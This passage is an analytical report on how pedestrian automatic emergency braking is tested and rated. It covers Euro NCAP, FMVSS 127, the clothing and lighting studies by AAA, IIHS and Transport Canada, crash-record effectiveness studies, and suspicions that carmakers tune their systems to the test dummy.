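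To claim the appearance layer, a manufacturer completes Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) and supplies at least three video clips of its choice, each three to five seconds long, in which the system classifies pedestrians of varied appearance. It also describes its driving data and, if willing, discloses its detection rates. Euro NCAP considers whether the manufacturer made "reasonable and appropriate efforts" to validate the system, and does not hold the detection rates to a fixed threshold.

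Three successful clips are very weak evidence of reliability. With enough driving, a system that recognised only one in ten people in long coats could easily produce three clips. The accompanying data could be much more informative, but manufacturers may leave commercially sensitive fields blank.

The appearance layer has little effect on a car's score. Euro NCAP divides the robustness points for each scenario equally among the layers that apply to it. The crossing scenarios have ten layers each, the turning scenarios have nine, and the scenario with a pedestrian walking along the road has seven. Across all of them, the appearance layer is worth about 0.11 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, or less than 0.2 per cent.

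The Euro NCAP trials also included a figure in a high-visibility jacket and another in a dark dress, but neither became an official track test. Palao and colleagues explain that the programme adopted only variations that laboratories could repeat consistently and at reasonable cost. They also concede that the programme "is not fully independent" where it relies on manufacturers' evidence. They call this arrangement transitional and expect robustness to count for more later. The next update is planned for 2029.

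### The American standard

The American standard, FMVSS 127, gives no partial credit, so a car fails if it hits the mannequin at 5 km/h, an impact that would still earn three quarters of the credit from Euro NCAP. The mannequin crosses at 5 or 8 km/h, moves along the road at 5 km/h or stands still in the lane. Some runs take place in daylight and others in darkness of at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, where the car's headlamps are the only other light. Euro NCAP uses streetlights for its night crossings but not for its night runs along the road.

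The stationary runs of the American test are the most relevant to how cars treat human-shaped objects. The test mannequin stands still in the lane with its back to the approaching car, and the car must treat this foam body much as it would a person. A shop mannequin standing upright in the same spot would be very similar.

NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. That November, the agency granted parts of the petitions against the standard and corrected an error in the scenario with a hidden pedestrian. In January 2025 it postponed these amendments, and J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance information, gives 20 March 2025 as their new effective date. The legal deadline for carmakers is 1 September 2029, but that date may not hold. In April 2026 the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that lawsuits and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers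 unsure whether the rule would take effect, when, and in what form.

### Rules in Europe and China, and reversing cars

UN Regulation 152 sets the legal minimum in Europe and is much narrower than the Euro NCAP rating. In its pedestrian test, a soft target crosses the car's path at a right angle at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h. At the higher speeds, the regulation permits a collision if the car has slowed enough. China's GB 39901-2025 replaces a recommended national standard for automatic emergency braking with a mandatory one for light vehicles, and it covers pedestrians as well as other vehicles.

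Reversing has to be considered separately because the sensors at the back of a car often differ from those at the front. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) places the child figure behind a reversing car. In some runs the figure crosses behind the car at 5 or 8 km/h, and in others it stands still while the car backs towards it at 4 or 8 km/h. The protocol also includes a test for drivers who press the wrong pedal, in which the car creeps towards a standing child figure and the accelerator is suddenly pressed when they are about 1.5 metres apart. In the United States, a proposal on rear automatic braking followed in 2026.

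For the runs with a standing child, the laboratory puts the figure in a resting position with its leg motion switched off, so a system that recognised pedestrians only by their swinging legs would fail. But at these speeds a car could pass by stopping for any obstacle of that size, so the result reveals little about how the car classified the figure.

### Who counts as a pedestrian

The two most detailed sets of tests cover the following people:

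| Property | Euro NCAP, 2026 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | Average man; child of six or seven | The same two |
| Posture | Upright in mid-stride; child also standing at rest in low-speed tests | Upright |
| Clothing | Shirt and trousers | Shirt and trousers |
| Motion across the road | Adult at 5 or 8 km/h; child at 5 km/h, from behind parked cars | Adult at 5 or 8 km/h; child at 5 km/h, from behind parked cars |
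| Motion along the road | Adult walking away from the car at 5 km/h | Adult walking away at 5 km/h or standing still |
| Other motion | Adult crossing in front of a turning car; child walking or standing behind a reversing car, or standing in front of a creeping one | None |
| Lighting | Daylight; night with streetlights for crossings and without them along the road | Daylight; darkness of at most 0.2 lux for some runs |
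| Weather | Dry | Dry |

The table leaves out many people. Neither programme includes a figure in a wheelchair, although Californian law, for example, counts wheelchair users as pedestrians. A wheelchair's metal frame might make its user easier for radar to detect, but the seated outline is unlike anything a camera has to recognise in these tests. Neither programme tests a figure sitting on the kerb or lying in the road after a fall. A person lying down has neither the upright outline nor the moving legs that the test figure imitates.

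No figure on the track wears a long coat, robe or skirt. These garments cover the gap between the legs, and a legs-apart posture was one of the features that helped cars recognise figures in the 2012 workshop. None carries an umbrella, pushes a pram or walks beside a bicycle, as the woman killed in Tempe was doing. In the runs along the road, the adult always has its back to the car. A working draft that Palao and colleagues reproduce also included the figure walking towards the car, but the final protocol does not.

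The tests also leave out children under six. Nearly a year after ISO published its infant and toddler figures, the July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's low-speed protocol still specifies only the child of six or seven. This is a serious gap for reversing cars, because a crawling infant is less than a third as tall as that child and may be below the view of a camera or sensor that would detect the older child.

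Detectors may well recognise people in long coats or wheelchairs, because manufacturers train their systems on recordings of real traffic, where long coats are common and wheelchairs are not especially rare. But no independent laboratory checks this as part of the rating, so buyers can't learn it from the number of stars. A manufacturer could choose a clip of a wheelchair user as evidence for the appearance or type layer, but Euro NCAP does not require one.

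### Tests for braking without cause

The tests described so far all check whether a car brakes when it should. To find out whether it also brakes when it should not, testers need situations in which the correct response is to do nothing, which engineers call true negatives.

In the two American tests, the car drives at 80 km/h over the steel plate or between two parked vehicles. Any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, about a quarter of the strength of an emergency stop. The first test shows whether radar mistakes a flat metal surface for an obstacle, and the second shows whether the car can determine its own path.

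Euro NCAP mentions true negatives only in connection with head-on collisions between cars. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in those scenarios, the manufacturer must submit a file showing that the system rarely brakes without cause in real traffic, and Euro NCAP may check this with track tests. The pedestrian scenarios have no such condition. The score for their crossing runs depends only on the speed at which the car hits the figure, so a car that braked earlier than necessary, or for the wrong reason, would score as well as one that braked correctly.

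One of the roadside layouts comes close to a negative test. Euro NCAP puts a second, motionless pedestrian figure beside the lane, 2.5 metres from the car's centreline, while the usual figure walks across about a metre further on. The car should recognise that the standing figure is not in its way and brake for the walking one. But a car that brakes for the standing figure by mistake will also stop before it reaches the walking one, and will earn full credit. Euro NCAP could test for false activation just by repeating the run without the walking figure and requiring the car to drive past.

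Even that run would not test whether a car can tell a figure from a person. The car should also drive past a living person standing still at the same spot, so it could classify the foam figure as human and still pass the test by predicting its own path correctly.

Euro NCAP does not allow the test background to contain "any silhouettes similar in shape to the test target". This is good laboratory practice, because a stray outline could make the car brake for something other than the test figure and spoil the measurement. But it also means that the programme does not measure a well-known weakness of pedestrian detectors, which is that they can mistake human-like shapes for people, although it could have done so.

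Manufacturers can report false activations in the data they submit. Euro NCAP defines these as braking for objects that do not exist or are outside the car's path. By that definition, braking for a statue is a false activation only if the statue is outside the car's path. UN Regulation 152 requires systems to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. Both rules depend on where the object is, not on whether it is a person.

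Neither Euro NCAP's frontal and low-speed protocols nor FMVSS 127 includes a human-shaped object that a car is supposed to recognise as something other than a pedestrian. The tests require a car to respond, under certain conditions, to an upright adult or child in a shirt and trousers, but they do not limit what else it may treat the same way. Two cars could both earn full marks even if only one of them labelled every statue, scarecrow and cardboard cut-out as a pedestrian.

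There are reasons not to test whether cars mistake figures for people. A car should generally not drive into a mannequin in its lane, so a test should not reward it for doing so. Penalising the mistake would also push manufacturers towards stricter detectors, which would miss more real pedestrians and might reject the test target as well.

These arguments are good reasons not to penalise cars that brake for a figure in the road, but less convincing reasons not to measure how cars classify figures beside it. As the Tempe crash showed, an object's label can determine the path the software predicts for it. A car that mistakes a shop mannequin on the pavement for a pedestrian might predict that it will step into the road, and might slow down or brake unnecessarily.

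Manufacturers have to limit how sensitive their detectors are, since drivers would not tolerate a car that kept stopping for shop displays. They set that limit using their own test drives, customer complaints and data from cars already on the road, and they don't have to publish it.

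## What happens when the test target is dressed differently

The official tests always use a figure in a shirt and trousers, so they cannot show how much a car's response depends on those clothes. Researchers can find out by changing only the outfit, which leaves the figure's shape, its walk and probably most of its radar echo the same. If a car brakes for the figure in a black shirt but hits it in a reflective one, the car was relying on something that the clothes changed.

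Braking is only indirect evidence of what the detector did. A car that fails to brake may have missed the figure or detected it but mislabeled it, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Outside researchers usually can't look inside the software, so they record when the car warns the driver, when it brakes and how fast it is going at impact.

### High-visibility clothing by day and by night

AAA, the American federation of motor clubs, has tested the same four models twice. *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) describes the first round, in which engineers drove a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry at foam figures on closed roads in California. By day, at 20 mph (32 km/h), the cars avoided a crossing adult in 40% of runs and a child emerging from between parked cars in 11%. None braked for an adult just after turning right. At night, the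 engineers drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) with low beams and no street lighting. In 16 runs, four per car, no car warned the driver or braked. According to the owners' manuals, the systems may not detect pedestrians in the dark.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeats the night test with newer versions of the four models and also compares two outfits. An articulated adult figure from 4activeSystems walked into the path of each car at 5 km/h while the car approached at 40 km/h. It wore either its standard clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material. Fluorescent dye looks unusually bright in daylight, while retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so at night it looks bright to a driver sitting just behind the headlamps. The fluorescent outfit met the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) Class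 3 standard, which road workers' and emergency crews' clothing commonly meets. Each car made five runs per outfit by day and five at night, 80 runs in all.

At night, with the figure in standard clothes, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, or 60%, compared with none in 2019. With the figure in high-visibility clothes they avoided it in 13 of 20. The totals suggest that the clothes made no difference, but the individual cars responded very differently:

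| Car, at night | Standard clothes: avoided | Standard clothes: no warning or braking | High-visibility: avoided | High-visibility: no warning or braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The Accord braked in three of the runs with standard clothes, avoiding the figure in two and hitting it at 17.5 km/h in the third. With high-visibility clothes, it hit the figure at about 40 km/h in all five runs. AAA calls this a "complete loss of detection", but it also says some systems may misclassify people in such clothes, and the measurements aren't enough to tell which happened.

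The Malibu did better when the figure wore the high-visibility clothes, and it warned the driver about a third of a second earlier on average. But in the two runs with the earliest warnings, it braked latest and hit the figure at 33 and 17 km/h.

With only five runs per outfit, differences between outfits could easily be due to chance. The Accord responded to the figure in three of its ten night runs, all with standard clothes. If clothing made no difference, that pattern would still occur about one time in twelve, and an improvement as large as the Malibu's would occur about one time in four. The Accord's result is therefore only suggestive on its own, but it resembles an earlier finding about another Honda.

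In daylight, the Accord, Camry and Malibu avoided the figure every time in both outfits. The Model 3's daytime results are harder to interpret because they partly depend on the test driver, who lifted off the accelerator after each warning. When the figure wore standard clothes, the car never braked automatically. It slowed only through regenerative braking, in which the electric motor acts as a generator, at no more than 0.2 g. That is too gentle to stop from 40 km/h in the distance available, so in the three runs without a collision the figure must have moved out of the car's path. It cleared the car by 14 to 22 cm. In the other two runs, the car hit it at about 26 km/h. When the figure wore high-visibility clothes, the car braked automatically in all five runs and avoided it in four. AAA suggests that regenerative braking was sufficient when the figure wore standard clothes, but that can't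 explain the two collisions.

In daylight, the Accord recognised the same outfit without difficulty, so neither the unusual colour nor the pattern of the reflective material was enough to prevent recognition. The car had trouble only when headlamps lit the clothes against a dark background.

### Reflective strips and a reflective jacket

AAA chose high-visibility clothes partly because of a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from model year 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult figure crossed from the near or far side.

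The figure wore one of four outfits. One was plain black and another plain white. The third added a highly reflective running jacket over the upper half of the black outfit. The fourth was the black outfit with 3 cm wide reflective strips on the limbs and major joints. This strip design works well on human drivers because people can recognise a walking body from a few points of light moving at its joints, an ability psychologists call biological motion perception.

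The researchers also varied the lighting at the crosswalk, from none to 10 lux and then 20 lux, the level that American federal guidance recommends. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100% means that the car stopped in time. These are the results for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams:

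| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The Forester stopped in every run but one. In that run, the figure wore the strips under 10 lux of lighting, and the car slowed by 82%. Over the whole study, which included a few runs with high beams, the Honda hit the figure in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%.

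The strips produced the clearest result. Under 20 lux the Mazda slowed by 84% for the figure in black, so it could evidently detect a dark body in that light. With a few narrow strips added to the same clothes, it did not slow at all. Without street lighting, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether clothing made a difference. Under 10 and 20 lux it slowed for black and white clothes but never for the strips or the jacket.

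With little or no street lighting, the Mazda slowed more when the target wore the jacket than when it wore plain black, but the Honda did not slow for the jacket. The same change of clothes can therefore help one detector and cause another to fail, so it is risky to generalise from one model to the next.

Each percentage in the table is an average of only about four runs. Kidd and Spivey moved on early if a car repeatedly failed to slow, or nearly stopped twice in a row, so the most consistent results often come from the fewest runs. A middling average such as 39% could mean that the car braked moderately each time, or that it braked hard in some runs and not at all in others. They did no significance tests, and the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothes as the lighting improved may well be noise. The zeros for the strips are more convincing, because they recur in two cars under all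 three levels of lighting.

The CR-V had earned "advanced", below the top grade of "superior", in the institute's own night-time rating, which uses the standard clothes. In a reply printed in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025), Honda called the new trials "non-standard pedestrian AEB testing" and said it would analyse the results. Mazda said its engineers were already using them. Kidd told the same outlet that pedestrians should keep wearing reflective strips, since human drivers do respond to them. This is sensible advice, because these braking systems are a backup for a driver who is still supposed to be watching the road.

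### Winter jackets, umbrellas and snow

Canada's transport department had already varied the figure's appearance. Its engineers pointed out that Canadians spend much of the year in thick jackets and hats, often with snow behind them, whereas the standard tests use a lightly dressed figure on bare asphalt. They ran more than 1,000 track tests with 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021, although each car faced only some of the 24 set-ups.

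For each car, the engineers first found the highest speed at which it avoided the standard figure five times in no more than seven attempts. They then changed the clothes or the background and generally repeated the test five times at that speed. This gave every car a baseline, which the Honda lacked in the unlit runs of the IIHS study, but it also meant testing each car at the limit of its ability. A car that reached its baseline partly by luck would tend to do worse on a repeat even if nothing had changed, so a few extra collisions are weak evidence that the new clothes mattered.

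When the adult figure wore a hat and a light or dark jacket, two cars did as well as before or better, and two did worse. A bag made no difference to two of the three cars tested with it, but the third then hit the figure in all five runs. When the figure also carried an umbrella, all five cars tested had more collisions than at baseline. The engineers concluded that colour had no significant effect and that changes to the silhouette mattered more.

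Four of five cars hit the adult figure more often when there was snow behind it, and three of four hit the child figure more often. The engineers kept the driving surface suitable for hard braking, so slippery roads were probably not the reason. The figure had not changed, which suggests that some detectors depended on its contrast with the background. Putting the figure on a scooter did not worsen the results in the two cars tested that way. The scooter left the outline of the upper body largely intact, while an umbrella hides or extends part of it.

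These cars are now several years old, and the improved night results in AAA's second round suggest that current systems may cope better. The Canadian results are still useful because they show that outline and background affected detection without any reflective material.

### Why a brighter figure can be harder to recognise

Poor lighting is the only possible cause that the researchers varied directly at night. With the figure in black and no street lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0 to 40% and the Mazda's from 30 to 68%. More light therefore helps these cars recognise a dark figure. Poor lighting does not explain why neither car responded to the figure wearing the strips, even under 20 lux.

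One possible explanation is camera saturation. In the dark, a camera lengthens its exposure or amplifies its signal to capture detail. A retroreflective surface can then return so much headlamp light that the pixels reach their maximum value and record only a white patch. The glare may spread to neighbouring pixels, or the camera may reduce its exposure and lose the dark clothes around the reflective parts. This would fit the Accord, which failed only at night. It fits the Mazda less well, since a large reflective jacket improved that car's response while narrow strips removed it. Testing the idea would require recording the raw camera images and checking them for saturation, which neither the AAA nor the IIHS study did.

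Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips broke up the body's outline, so that the systems registered a "segmented form" rather than a complete person. A jacket lights up the whole torso, whereas strips on black cloth show up as scattered short bright lines. This explanation fits the Mazda better than saturation does, and the Canadian umbrella results give it some indirect support. It could also apply to the Honda, which may have registered the bright jacket as a torso without legs. A direct test would compare the strips with a suit that reflected equally strongly all over. If the car recognised the suit but missed the strips, the broken outline would be the likelier cause. If it missed both, saturation would be more likely.

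The two researchers left open whether strips would do less harm on the bright fabric that road workers wear, where the cloth between the strips is easier to see. AAA's later test partly answers this. Three of its four cars did at least as well with the Class 3 outfit as with standard clothes, but the Accord did not respond at all. Bright fabric therefore doesn't guarantee that a car will respond, though comparing different cars can't show whether the fabric helped.

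The outfits may also have been rare in the detectors' training images. A detector can learn to recognize people with many different outlines, but only if its training data include enough examples, and people in reflective clothing at night are probably a small share of ordinary traffic. This explanation is compatible with the others, since a broken outline is mainly a problem for software trained on few examples of one. Daytime images of road workers might not help much, because the same clothes look very different under headlamps. Outside researchers can't easily check this explanation because they don't have the manufacturers' training data. A manufacturer could add night images of people in reflective clothes, retrain the detector and repeat the test with the same camera. If the failures disappeared, gaps in the training data would be the likely cause.

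Differences in sensors may matter too. All three cars in the IIHS study used cameras, and the Honda and the Mazda also had radar. Subaru's system has long relied on a pair of forward cameras, which measure distance by comparing two views. That could help it detect a solid object in the road even when the outline is confusing, but the study did not test whether this was why the Forester did better. Radar did not prevent the failures in the Honda and the Mazda. Cloth changes a radar echo much less than it changes a night-time camera image, so the radar in these cars probably received an echo from the figure, and the cars probably failed to brake because their cameras did not confirm that it was a pedestrian, though this is unproven.

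### Would the cars miss people in the same clothes?

AAA and IIHS tested seven cars between them, each driven at 40 km/h toward an adult figure walking across the road. Neither study included figures standing still, bending down or facing along the road, as road workers often do. The results show that some recent systems fail with some reflective clothes, but not what share of cars on the road would fail.

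The results also come from a foam figure, and a person could be easier or harder to recognise in the same outfit. Strips on a living person's wrists and ankles would show more of the walking motion than strips on a typical test figure, whose arms stay still, and this might help a detector that uses movement. But the figure's upright pose probably makes it easier to detect than a worker leaning over a traffic cone.

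To show that cars miss people as often as they miss the dummy, researchers would have to test several volunteers and the dummy with the same cars, lighting and positions. Both would need to be tested in standard and reflective clothes, because otherwise a difference might come from the dummy's foam rather than the clothes. If reflective clothes reduced detection equally for both, the track results would apply to people.

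The volunteers could not safely rely on the car to brake. Warnings would be a poor substitute, because the Accord, when it responded at night, warned only 7 to 11 metres from the figure. It would be safer to have a robot stop the car well short of the crossing and to record the label its software gave the person at each distance. This would require the manufacturer's help and many runs. If a car missed the figure about half the time, measuring the difference in miss rate between the figure and people to within ten percentage points would take nearly 200 runs with each.

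Researchers could also use crash records, comparing cars with and without pedestrian AEB to see whether the system prevented fewer collisions with people in reflective clothes than with others on similarly lit roads. IIHS has compared lighting conditions this way and found a negligible benefit on dark roads. Doing the same for clothing would require crash reports that recorded what the pedestrian was wearing. It would also require an estimate of how many people in each kind of clothing the cars had passed safely, because human drivers notice reflective clothes sooner and may avoid the collision before the automatic brakes are needed.

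## Whether systems are tuned to the test target

The failures with reflective clothing raise the suspicion that manufacturers fit their systems too closely to the standard target. "Tuning to the test" can mean several things, only one of which is cheating.

Manufacturers can tune a car to pass by buying the same foam figure, running the published scenarios on their own tracks and adjusting the system after each failure, for example by widening the camera's view or letting the software brake on weaker evidence. Test programmes want this, since ratings are meant to make cars better, but the improvement may not extend beyond the tested conditions. Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, said that when companies need five stars, "you optimise your vehicle to become five stars", and called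 this the programme's downside. A car tuned this way would do well at the tested speeds and positions but noticeably worse just outside them, and Palao and colleagues saw this pattern in some of the cars they tried.

Manufacturers can also train the detector on the target. Engineers record the figure with the car's own sensors and add the recordings to the training data under the label "pedestrian". The detector then learns the features the figure shares with people, and perhaps also features peculiar to the figure, such as its blank face or the platform under its feet. This is hard to call dishonest, because a car has to respond to the foam figure to pass, and if a detector rejected the figure, its makers would have to train it to respond somehow. A sign of this training would be that the detector recognises the figure sooner, or with more confidence, than a person of the same size in the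 same pose and clothes. Checking for this would require data from inside the car, so outsiders cannot say how common the practice is.

Tuning becomes cheating when the software recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. A car could infer that it is on a test track from its GPS position or from the unnaturally steady steering of a robot. It could then brake on much weaker evidence than it would on the road, where false activations annoy customers. This would raise its score without making it safer. Testers could detect this by repeating the test with the same car and figure at an undisclosed place and seeing whether the car did worse. Volkswagen did something similar with emissions. It altered the software in as many as 11 million vehicles so that they emitted far less nitrogen oxide in tests than on the road, according to McFarland's *A tweet launched an investigation into Tesla's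 Autopilot software*.

### Two detectors with the same score

The harm from close fitting does not depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose that three quarters of pedestrians look much like the test target and a quarter do not, because they wear long coats, use wheelchairs or push prams. Detector A finds 99% of both groups. Detector B finds 99% of the people who resemble the target but only 80% of the others. Their overall miss rates are

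A: 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 1% = 1%

B: 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%

B misses nearly six times as many people as A, and 87% of those it misses come from the quarter who look unlike the target. The two perform equally on the track because every run uses the target, so a thousand more runs would not tell them apart. Five runs with a figure resembling people in that quarter probably would, since A would have a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of detecting it every time and B a 33% chance (0.80⁵).

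The percentages are invented, and a real case like B could arise without tuning. Gaps in ordinary training data could produce the same weakness, so the poor results in the clothing trials do not prove that a manufacturer tuned its system to the test.

The example also assumes that the foam figure is exactly as hard to detect as the people who resemble it, which may make the test look more reliable than it is. If training on the figure raised its detection rate to 99% while the rate for similar-looking people stayed at 95%, the track result would overstate the car's performance for everybody.

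### How the target was fitted to the cars

Developers have also tuned a test dummy to suit vehicle systems. Grover, Avery and Knight, in *The Development of a Consumer Test Procedure for Pedestrian Sensitive AEB*, describe how insurers' researchers, carmakers and suppliers prepared the tests that Euro NCAP introduced in 2016. In late 2014 they held two workshops, one in Germany on the dummy's radar echo and one in Britain on its clothes. Manufacturers brought instrumented cars to see whether the cars recognised the dummy, and 4activeSystems brought alternative parts. Afterwards, the developers changed components inside the body and one in the foot to alter the radar echo. They chose a black top, black hair and blue trousers because these worked best together against a variety of backgrounds.

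One of the cars that prompted this work was a Mercedes E-Class, whose system did not respond adequately to an earlier version of the figure. Discussion with Mercedes suggested that the figure's radar echo was stronger than a real pedestrian's, which lowered the software's confidence. The same echo caused no problems for other makers' software. If Mercedes was right, its system was better at distinguishing the figure from a real pedestrian, and adjusting the figure to suit that system made the figure more like a person.

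The direction is less clear with the new articulated child figure, which cars recognised less well than the version with fixed legs. The developers thought its posture was probably the cause and began changing it. As with the 2012 child figures, there is no record of a comparison with real children.

The developers also chose the scenarios partly by what cars could do. They had first planned for a child to run out from behind parked cars at 8 km/h and meet the near side of the car's front, but the best systems they tried slowed the car by only about 5 km/h. In the final version the child runs a little more slowly and meets the middle of the car. They postponed tests in darkness, which they expected to be difficult to standardise, although the British crash data suggested these tests were important. Two groups of crashes in which people typically crossed in the dark made up 21% of pedestrian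 casualties but 42% of deaths.

Such compromises make sense because if every car fails a test, better systems earn no credit and manufacturers have little reason to fit one at all. The final scenarios did separate cars. A Mini with a single camera mostly just reduced its impact speed, while a Lexus with radar, two cameras and infrared sensors avoided almost every collision except with the hidden child. But the scenarios were based on both crash data and the abilities of existing systems, so a good score in 2016 was weaker evidence of how a car would perform in the situations in which pedestrians most often die.

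### What crash records show

Crash studies can check these systems without using a foam figure. Researchers can rarely measure how far each car drives or how many pedestrians it meets, so most use induced exposure. They compare the number of collisions the system should prevent with the number it cannot affect, usually those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. These rear-end collisions serve as a proxy for the amount of driving.

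Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, applied this method to Swedish records from 2012 to 2022. Cars with pedestrian AEB hit 438 pedestrians, and other vehicles struck 1,361 such cars from behind, a ratio of 0.322. Cars without it hit 1,690 pedestrians, and 4,206 were struck from behind, a ratio of 0.402. The first ratio is 0.80 times the second, so pedestrian AEB was associated with about 20% fewer pedestrian crashes.

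PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is the largest study, produced by a partnership of carmakers and the US government. It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. It estimated that pedestrian AEB reduced injury crashes between the front of a single car and a "non-motorist" by 8.5%, and fatal and serious crashes by 10%. "Non-motorist" includes cyclists and wheelchair users as well as people on foot. In the same data, AEB for vehicles ahead reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%.

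An older study, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), compared cars with and without the system on models where it was optional, using both induced exposure and crash rates per insured vehicle year. *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems for pedestrians*, by Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall, analyzed Swedish crashes earlier.

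| Study | Country | Fewer crashes overall | In darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | United States | 27% | 33% with artificial lighting, including dawn and dusk; no difference without it |
| Kullgren and colleagues | Sweden | 8% | No reduction |
| Amin and colleagues | Sweden | 20%, give or take 10 points | 17%, give or take 18 points |
| PARTS | United States | 8.5% (range 3.6 to 13.2%) | No detectable difference between lighting conditions |

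The overall figure for Cicchino's study comes from IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). The overall figure for the earlier Swedish study comes from a USDOT summary, *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024).

The evidence on how well pedestrian AEB works in the dark is weak. Cicchino's study covered nearly 1,500 crashes, but Automotive Fleet's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems fail to reduce crashes after dark* notes that only about 650 of them had the detail needed to separate lighting conditions. The newer Swedish estimate for darkness is almost as high as the one for daylight, but its margin of error includes zero. PARTS found no sign that the benefit varied with light, though it warns that its sample may have been too small to show a difference. The newest studies neither confirm that pedestrian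 AEB works in the dark nor repeat the earlier finding that it doesn't.

It is unclear why the American estimates differ so much. PARTS included cyclists and subtracted a correction for recent model years, because newer cars also have fewer crashes for other reasons. Neither PARTS nor the Swedish researchers knew how drivers behaved before a crash, and PARTS could not tell whether drivers had switched the system off.

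All these reductions are far smaller than track tests might suggest. Amin and colleagues contrast the 20% reduction they found with simulations that predicted an 84 to 87% lower risk of death, and conclude that regulatory and consumer tests do not seem valid for real-life scenarios. Their data don't support so strong a claim, because the simulations estimated deaths, while their Swedish study counted crashes and did not look at any car's test score.

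Tuning to the target's appearance can hardly be the main cause of the gap. If detector B's car stopped in time whenever it detected someone, it would prevent 94% of its pedestrian crashes. Appearance alone could reduce that to 20% only if about four in five of the people at risk looked so unlike the target that the car missed them all. Speed, darkness, people who step out too late to avoid and systems set to brake less readily to avoid false activations probably matter more. By the same arithmetic, A and B differ by less than five percentage points, and the margins of error in the table are at least that large, so crash studies cannot distinguish them.

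Amin and colleagues also checked whether pedestrians hit by cars with the system had milder injuries, as would be expected if it often slowed the car without stopping it. Serious injuries were equally common with the system (17 of 138 people, or 12%) and without it (67 of 562, also 12%). The researchers suggest that the system either prevented the crash altogether or did nothing, which would fit a detector that fails outright on some people, as B does. But 17 cases are few, and crashes that the system softened into harmless bumps never reached the hospital records. The crashes that remained could therefore look just as severe even if the braking helped.

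#### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

None of the four studies answers this, because they compare cars with and without the system, not cars with high and low scores. PARTS did not distinguish between manufacturers' designs. A direct test would group models by their pedestrian AEB rating and compare their crash rates, allowing for differences in drivers and vehicles. This is feasible, since Amin and colleagues cite earlier research that did something similar for the impact tests on car fronts. It found that pedestrians had less severe injuries when hit by cars with high Euro NCAP scores.

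The evidence that systems are tuned to the braking tests is limited and indirect. Cicchino found a benefit in daylight and at moderate speeds, the kind of conditions that the early tests covered. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, a summary from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that cars with the system had about a third fewer pedestrian crashes on roads with limits up to 35 mph, but no fewer at 50 mph or above. Half the systems that IIHS tested in daylight were earning its top grade, although three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen at night, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*.

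Tuning systems to a daylight test would produce that pattern, but the pattern would be expected even without such tuning, because cameras need light and stopping distance grows steeply with speed. AAA measured an improvement at night between 2019 and 2025, after programmes had begun to test in the dark, which makes it plausible that manufacturers follow the tests. It is still uncertain whether people on unlit roads have benefited.

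### The programme names in Tesla's software

The best-known suspicion of outright cheating concerns Tesla. In September 2022, shortly after the Model Y earned the highest overall score under Euro NCAP's new protocol, a Twitter user called Green, who analyses Tesla's software, reported that the company had added the name ANCAP to its code. The code already named Euro NCAP, the Korean programme and a Chinese test site. Green wondered whether test laboratories received cars with "tweaked settings". According to Drive's *Tesla questioned over hidden crash test code*, this was not a direct accusation of cheating. Electrek later reported a firmer claim from Green, that Tesla gave the testers "one-off builds" with altered driver-assistance settings that the driver could not see.

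Euro NCAP investigated, and its programme director, Aled Williams, gave the fullest answer in CarExpert's *Is Tesla modifying cars and software specifically for crash testing* (2022). He said Euro NCAP had learned that the names only identified the region a car was configured for, since traffic signs and laws differ. All production cars carried the same code, and the ANCAP entry appeared when the Model Y went on sale in Australasia. Williams also told McFarland that Euro NCAP had asked Tesla whether its cars used GPS to recognise a test track, and "they absolutely deny that this is done". Euro NCAP examined the updates to its test cars and found no fault. Green replied that Japan has its own road signs and markings but did not appear in the list. Williams declined to comment on that, and Tesla did not answer reporters' questions.

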